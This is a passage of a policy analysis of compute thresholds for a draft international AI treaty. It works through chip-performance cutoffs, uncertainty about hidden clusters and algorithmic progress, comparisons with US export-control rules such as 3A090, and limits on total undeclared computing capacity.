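Scher and colleagues set their ban at 10^24 FLOP partly as a buffer against better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier in August 2025, took three times as much compute to train. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, developers could match DeepSeek-V3 within the cap after one year. If it grew sixfold each year, they could do so after seven months. That margin is small, given that MIRI expected the agreement to take one to two years to come into force.

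The models that Kaplan describes are a better comparison. If a frontier model of 2026 takes 10^26 FLOP to train, developers could train an equally capable model under a cap of 10^24 FLOP after 4.2 years if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, or after 2.6 years if it improves sixfold. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous such a model would be. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and it calls its own choice of cap a gamble.

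In addition to the buffer, Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. This restriction would reduce g. The article also restricts research into distributed training outside monitored facilities, which affects e, and research into faster or more efficient AI chips, which affects h. Governments would monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest, but research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

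To enforce the restrictions, inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But AI may soon do much of the research. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Patel and Han cite the observation that automated researchers could improve datasets just by training on different versions and comparing the results. Monitoring these people wouldn't reveal such a project, and MIRI acknowledges that widespread AI research ability would make the restrictions harder to verify.

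For declared runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft adds a list of approved techniques. Inspectors would check the training code against it, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Operators of a covert cluster could ignore the list. Scher and colleagues hope to learn about any continuing progress by evaluating models from the supervised band. But developers in that band may use only approved methods, so their models would show little of what a violator could do with methods discovered in secret.

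### Whether revisions could keep pace

The draft lets the head of its technical body immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of a covered cluster and the boundaries of restricted research if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and either country can veto approval.

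The next table shows the reduction each rate of progress would require over 30 days, over the 120 days governments have to register their clusters, and over the two years the draft's staged timetable allows for finding the smallest clusters.

| g | 30 days | 120 days | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3% | 12% | 56% |
| 3 | 9% | 30% | 89% |
| 6 | 14% | 45% | 97% |

Changing the threshold is quick enough at any of these rates, but finding the chips is not, because a lower threshold covers products that people have already bought. If the search takes two years and g is 3, the threshold will have fallen ninefold by the time inspectors finish, and they will have to start again with much slower and more common chips. If g is 1.5, it will have fallen by a little more than half, which a well-run agency might handle.

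Negotiators could instead set the threshold low enough to last until the next revision takes effect. With yearly reviews and 120 days for registration, it has to remain safe for about 16 months. In the worked example, the threshold would start at 94 trillion FLOP/s if g is 1.5, at 37 trillion if g is 3, and at 15 trillion if g is 6, which would cover the P100 from the first day.

They would also need to know g, and a sudden rise in it is hard to recognize. When Ho and colleagues tested their index on simulated data, it could detect within two to three months that the pace of progress had doubled, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Under a treaty, the index would have even less data, because a secret project doesn't publish benchmark scores. Two rival governments would have to agree on a burdensome reduction based on evidence of this quality.

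Chips on sale pose the hardest timing problem because a chip that is exempt when sold may stay in use for years, as Summit's V100s did. To exempt a new product safely, negotiators have to compare it with the threshold that will apply at the end of its working life. For a chip that lasts five years, the threshold would be 21 trillion FLOP/s if g is 1.5 and less than 1 trillion if g is 3. The lower threshold would cover almost any useful processor. If research limits could hold progress to 10% a year, the threshold would be about 100 trillion, and most office computers and many gaming cards could stay outside the treaty.

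## How uncertain the threshold is and how it compares with existing chip rules

Nobody can know in advance how many chips a violator will hide, how long they will run or how good its software will be. If the estimate of any one of these is off by a factor of three, the threshold will be too. Errors in several estimates can compound or cancel, so negotiators need a way to combine them.

### Combining the inputs

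The formula multiplies its inputs, so their logarithms add:

log r = log C − log N − log T − log(u × e)

Suppose negotiators are 90% sure that a violator could use between 1,000 and 100,000 chips, for between 90 and 730 days, with a combined utilization and scaling efficiency (u × e) of between 0.1 and 0.5. A simple assumption is that each input is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The midpoint is then the square root of the product of the two ends. For duration, it is √(90 × 730), or 256 days. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the midpoints give

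r = 10^25 / (10,000 × 256 × 86,400 × 0.224) ≈ 2.02 × 10^14

or about 202 trillion FLOP/s. This is the median: the true value is as likely to be above it as below.

To find the range around the median, measure how far each input's midpoint is from its ends, in powers of ten. If the inputs are independent, these distances combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1.00² + 0.45² + 0.35²) ≈ 1.15

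Since 10^1.15 is about 14, the 90% range for the threshold runs from 14 trillion to 2,900 trillion FLOP/s. At the low end, the treaty would have to cover the P100, and at the high end even the B200 would be exempt. Taking the worst end of every input at once widens the range to between 3 trillion and 12,900 trillion FLOP/s, but every error would have to push the threshold in the same direction.

| Input | 90% range | Midpoint | Distance to either end (powers of ten) | Share of variance |
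|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, N | 1,000 to 100,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Duration, T | 90 to 730 days | 256 days | 0.45 | 16% |
| Efficiency, u × e | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.35 | 9% |

The last column, calculated from the squares of the distances, shows where better evidence would help most. Knowing the violator's efficiency exactly would barely narrow the range, to between 16 trillion and 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. If better detection narrowed the number of chips to between 3,000 and 30,000, the range would shrink to between 37 trillion and 1,200 trillion FLOP/s. A government that can fund only one research program should therefore fund work on finding small data centers.

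These initial ranges are somewhat too favorable to the treaty. The largest data center known to have escaped the satellite classifier drew 3.2 megawatts, enough for about 3,000 H100s, so 3,000 chips is a more realistic low end than 1,000. At the high end, even the AI Futures Project's optimistic estimate leaves about 300,000 chips undetected. Efficiency could also be higher. The best A100 result, 51%, would become about 90% in 16-bit terms on a chip that gains as much from 8-bit training as the models in *LLMQ* did.

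With 3,000 to 300,000 chips, an efficiency of 0.1 to 0.9 and the same durations, the 90% range becomes 3 trillion to 790 trillion FLOP/s, slightly wider than before, and the number of chips still accounts for about 70% of the variance. The median falls to 50 trillion FLOP/s, a quarter of its earlier value, so two panels of experts could use the same method with defensible input ranges and disagree about whether to cover most gaming cards.

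### Three years of progress

Suppose negotiators lower the cap each year to hold capability constant. They want a threshold that will still be right in three years, and they are 90% sure that the compute needed for a given capability will fall by a factor of between 1.5 and 6 a year. Over three years, this compounds to a factor of between 3.4 and 216, with a geometric midpoint of 27.

With the initial ranges for the other inputs, the median threshold drops to 7.5 trillion FLOP/s. The 90% range runs from 0.26 trillion, much slower than a current phone processor, to 218 trillion.

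| Source of uncertainty | Share of variance today | Share after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 75% | 47% |
| Algorithmic progress | none | 38% |
| Duration | 16% | 10% |
| Efficiency | 9% | 6% |

The uncertainty about progress grows with time, while the uncertainty about hidden chips stays constant in this calculation. After about three years and four months, the uncertainty about progress is the larger of the two.

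That result assumes that the pace is unknown but steady, so a guess that is too high or too low for the first year errs in the same direction every year. If each year's pace were instead independent of the last, fast and slow years would partly cancel, and progress would account for only 17% of the variance after three years. The evidence fits neither pattern exactly. For example, OpenAI's pretraining improved slowly for years and then suddenly sped up.

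### When the inputs move together

The calculation also assumes that knowing one input tells negotiators nothing about the others. This is convenient but wrong.

Large clusters tend to be less efficient. If efficiency falls in proportion to N^(−0.25), as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect for one kind of bandwidth limit, the 90% range narrows to 23–1,800 trillion FLOP/s. A well-connected cluster would lose less efficiency than this on a run of 10^25 FLOP, so the real effect is probably smaller.

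Weak chips also draw more power for the same work, which makes them harder to hide in large numbers. At 40% utilization, a 180-day run to 10^25 FLOP takes about 2 megawatts of H100 servers but about 43 megawatts of P100 servers. The lowest thresholds in the range come from cases in which the violator has close to 100,000 chips. If those were P100s, they would draw about 56 megawatts, so the calculation probably exaggerates the danger from very old hardware. This doesn't apply to slow chips that are efficient, such as the L4, which NVIDIA rates at 72 watts. With the same proportion of server overhead, 100,000 L4s would need about 13 megawatts.

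Other correlations between inputs widen the range. A state that is good at hiding chips may also be good at keeping a project secret for years and at recruiting skilled engineers. If every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.5, the range would be 6 trillion to 6,600 trillion FLOP/s. Nobody has the data to estimate these correlations, so the second digit of any of these numbers means little.

### Choosing a percentile

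A treaty needs a single number, and the median is a poor choice. If negotiators set the threshold at the median of 202 trillion FLOP/s, there is a 50% chance that the true value is lower. In that case, a violator could reach the cap using only chips just under the threshold, which the treaty wouldn't cover.

The percentile they choose for the threshold is therefore the risk of failure they accept, given that somebody tries to cheat and can obtain such chips.

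| Risk of failure | Threshold with initial ranges (trillion FLOP/s) | Threshold with revised ranges (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 202 | 50 |
| 25% | 68 | 16 |
| 10% | 26 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 14 | 3.2 |

A threshold that is too high is harder to correct than one that is too low. If it is too high, a violator can train a forbidden model on chips that nobody tracks, and the other parties may not find out until the model is in use. Lowering the threshold afterwards doesn't recover those chips. If it is too low, the mistake is obvious right away because owners of ordinary computers complain about registration, inspectors waste time on gaming cafés, and governments hesitate to sign. The parties can then exempt some products.

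This asymmetry favors a low percentile, and a simple model of the costs shows how low. Suppose the cost of an error is proportional to its size on the logarithmic scale, and setting the threshold too high by some factor costs k times as much as setting it too low by the same factor. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is then at the percentile

1 / (1 + k)

If setting the threshold too high is three times as harmful as setting it too low, negotiators should choose the 25th percentile of the threshold estimates. If it is nineteen times as harmful, they should choose the 5th. A ratio of nineteen doesn't seem too high for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe.

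The model fails when the low threshold is unworkable. At 3.2 trillion FLOP/s, the treaty would have to cover a large part of the world's personal computers, and inspectors would be less likely to find the few chips that mattered. Once the threshold is low enough to cover mass-market products, registration costs rise much faster than the logarithm of the threshold falls.

Negotiators also have to avoid being cautious about the same thing twice, as they would be if they lowered the cap to leave a margin for error and then chose the 5th percentile. It would be clearer to base the cap on what they fear a model could do, and to use the percentile only to account for what they don't know about a violator's hardware.

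### How American export rules draw the line

The United States has regulated chips by their performance since 2022, although for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a control category for advanced chips, 3A090, and required a license to send them to China. Its stated aim was to restrict China's access to computing for modernizing its military, designing weapons and monitoring its citizens, and it doesn't mention a training cap.

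A chip had to meet two tests to fall into the category. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, had to be at least 4,800. Its total transfer rate with other chips had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The A100 met both, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA responded with the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second, and sold it in China without a license.

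Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* describes a second category with a much lower threshold, for chips that perform 8 trillion operations per second or transfer 150 gigabytes per second. This category mainly restricted sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea. A government can evidently set a very low legal threshold if it affects most buyers only slightly.

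A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for links because officials had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It also replaced the old measure of speed with total processing performance (TPP), because companies had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of "operations".

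The new rule added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor in square millimeters. The stated purpose was to stop buyers from combining many smaller data-center chips to match the power of restricted ones. Treaty drafters worry about the same loophole, but the officials who wrote the rule tried to close it without deciding how many chips a buyer might combine.

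| Category in the 2023 rule | TPP | Performance density | Lowest 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, main test | 4,800 or more | any | 300 |
| 3A090.a, dense chips | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 100 |
| 3A090.b, medium speed | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 150 |
| 3A090.b, medium density | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | 100 |

Exporters could send the less powerful 3A090.b chips to China after notifying the government, unless officials objected within 25 days. The rule exempted chips below 4,800 that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers, so that it wouldn't cover more consumer products over time.

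Density can distinguish chips that a speed threshold would treat alike. The V100 and the L4 have almost the same TPP, but the V100's processor covers 815 square millimeters and the L4's about 295, so their densities are roughly 2.5 and 6.6. By these figures, the L4 falls into the stricter category and the V100 into neither. This classification suits a treaty fairly well because the L4 can train at 8 bits and uses far less power, but density doesn't measure either property directly and mostly reflects how modern the chip's manufacturing process is.

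The exemption for consumer chips is less useful to a treaty, because a covert cluster can contain gaming cards. The RTX 4090 did not qualify for the exemption. The rule uses a chip's highest score, and the card's faster 16-bit rating of about 330 trillion operations per second gives it a TPP of about 5,280. At its ordinary training speed of 165 trillion, it would have scored only 2,640. NVIDIA released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that fell below 4,800.

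In 2026 the US government changed who could buy the chips more than it changed which chips the rules covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, made it easier to get a license to sell some powerful chips to China. Officials now consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X do. The official reason for the change is to preserve the security benefits of American leadership in AI. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips before export.

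A TPP of 21,000 corresponds to about 1,310 trillion FLOP/s and is more than four times the 4,800 line. Exporters still need a license for chips between the two, so coverage starts at the lower figure. The higher figure is the point at which officials stop considering a sale.

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It requires licenses to supply data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain the licenses, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of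 AI chips abroad* (2026).

The official summary of the November rule lists no change to the speed tests. In its May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still used the 3A090.a and 3A090.b categories from 2023, so 4,800 appears to remain the main cutoff for data-center chips.

### Which caps the 4,800 line could protect

Since 4,800 is a well-known number that chip makers already apply, negotiators may be tempted to adopt it. Running the formula in reverse shows what they would get. A chip at the line performs 300 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. In 180 days at 40% utilization, it completes

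300 × 10^12 × 15,552,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1.87 × 10^21

operations. Dividing the cap by this gives the number of chips a violator would need. The power figures in the table assume that each chip and its share of a server draw as much as an A100 does, or about 743 watts. The last two columns give the chance that the true threshold lies below 300 trillion FLOP/s, in which case the 4,800 line would fail.

| Training cap (FLOP) | Chips needed | Server power (MW) | Risk of failure, initial ranges | Risk of failure, revised ranges |
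|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 540 | 0.4 | 95% | 99% |
| 10^25 | 5,400 | 4 | 60% | 86% |
| 10^26 | 54,000 | 40 | 12% | 38% |
| 10^27 | 540,000 | 400 | under 1% | 5% |

The line would be almost useless for a cap of 10^24, because 540 chips fit in an ordinary-looking building. It is also too high for a cap of 10^25. A violator of that cap would need about 4 megawatts, and nobody has shown that satellites can reliably find a data center of that size.

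For a cap of 10^26 FLOP, whether the threshold is adequate depends on how well inspectors can find several sites that work together. A single 40-megawatt site would be conspicuous, but five 8-megawatt sites might not be. For a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold looks adequate today, but it would have to fall if negotiators lowered the cap as algorithms improved.

The density tests make the American rules stricter on modern data-center chips than this calculation suggests, covering some of them starting at 100 trillion FLOP/s. Gaming cards remain the weak point because the rules exempt them up to a score of 4,800. A card just below that score may run at only 150 trillion FLOP/s when adding up results at 32 bits, so a violator would need about 10,700 of them to reach 10^25 FLOP.

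The export rules have a different purpose from a treaty cap, so it would be unfair to call them a failure on this basis. They are meant to deny a rival the best hardware, and a rival that has to use twice as many inferior chips pays more and falls behind. Verifying a cap means tracking the inferior chips as well, since they can also be used to reach it. The export rules also depend on where a chip is going. They let American companies buy as many H100s at home as they like, and they don't require anyone to keep a register of Chinese chips that Chinese companies use in China. A treaty would have to cover the same chip in every country.

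The history of the existing chip rules is still a useful warning. Within four years, officials added a test for interconnect bandwidth, removed it, introduced one for performance density, and then used memory bandwidth to decide which license applications to consider. Manufacturers designed chips to fall below the thresholds, and no treaty could prevent that.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also had to act quickly. When companies asked for more time to prepare for the 2022 rule, the bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let buyers in China stockpile equipment. A treaty that announced its chip threshold months before it took effect would likewise let potential violators stockpile chips.

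### A limit on total capacity

The number of hidden chips causes most of the uncertainty in the per-chip threshold, but negotiators need it only because they are trying to regulate chips one at a time. If they move N to the other side of the formula, they get a limit on the total speed of all the undeclared chips that a violator could combine:

N × r = C / (T × u × e)

For a cap of 10^25 FLOP and the initial ranges, the median limit is about 2.0 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 2,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 550 to 7,600. Each end of that range is within a factor of four of the median, compared with a factor of 14 for the per-chip threshold.

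A total is also closer to what the parties care about. 2,000 H100s and 16,000 V100s are roughly equally dangerous, and a total treats them that way. A manufacturer also can't evade it by making each chip a little slower. Koopmanschap and Barten start from this idea. They hold that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control, and they require monitoring of every combination of chips above the compute threshold.

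Negotiators no longer have to guess how many chips are hidden when they write the limit, but inspectors still have to establish that number when they check compliance. A group of 2,000 H100s, including its servers, draws less than 3 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, which would exceed the limit several hundred times over even if many of them turned out to be harmless.

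A total also needs a rule about which chips to count. A million RTX 4090s in homes across a large country have a combined speed of about 167,000 H100-equivalents, and counting them would put that country in violation on the first day. To exclude them, the treaty must either exempt slow chips or count only chips that are linked. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts only linked chips, with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents per cluster, but that limit leaves open how many such clusters one owner may have.

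Similar difficulties arise in American law. The 2022 export rule defines a supercomputer by its collective capacity, which, in the wording KPMG quotes, must reach 100 petaflops (10^17 FLOP/s) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. About 1,500 H100s would qualify by the 64-bit measure, but they might not if their owner spread them through a larger building. In comments on the rule, one company complained that a customer could buy a computer below the limit and quietly expand it later, so an exporter couldn't rely on what the customer said at the time of sale.

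That complaint is the best argument for a per-chip threshold, because a seller cannot know what else the buyer owns or will buy next year. Koopmanschap and Barten accept the point, and write that an agreement must specify which types of chips to track if it is to enforce a limit on computing.

A limit on total computing power can also work at the point of sale if one office approves every sale and keeps a running total. The "AI Diffusion Rule" of January 2025 would have set such limits for most countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes its quotas, which limited the combined TPP of the advanced chips that each country could import. The standard quota was 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in six days, so the quota was far too large to enforce a cap at that level. The government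 never enforced the rule and withdrew it in November 2026.

The January 2026 policy on sales to China sets another limit on totals. An exporter must certify that it will ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States.

Both of these limits depend on a per-chip definition. The quotas counted only "advanced" chips, and the limit on shipments applies only to products that already need a license. Without such a definition, the licensing office would have had to include every phone and laptop in its totals.

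A treaty could combine a per-chip line and a total in the same way. The line would determine which products go on the register, and the total would determine how much computing capacity may be missing from it. For registered products, inspectors could compare production records with what owners declare. Chips below the line would still need a separate estimate, and the treaty would have to subtract their likely contribution from the allowed total.

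Auditors could also use this to work out how accurate the register has to be. Suppose a country declares a million H100-equivalents, and the treaty allows 2,000 to be missing. A 0.2% error in the register would use up the entire allowance, even if no chips below the threshold were contributing to a covert run. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the allowance would be 20,000, and the register could be wrong by 2%.
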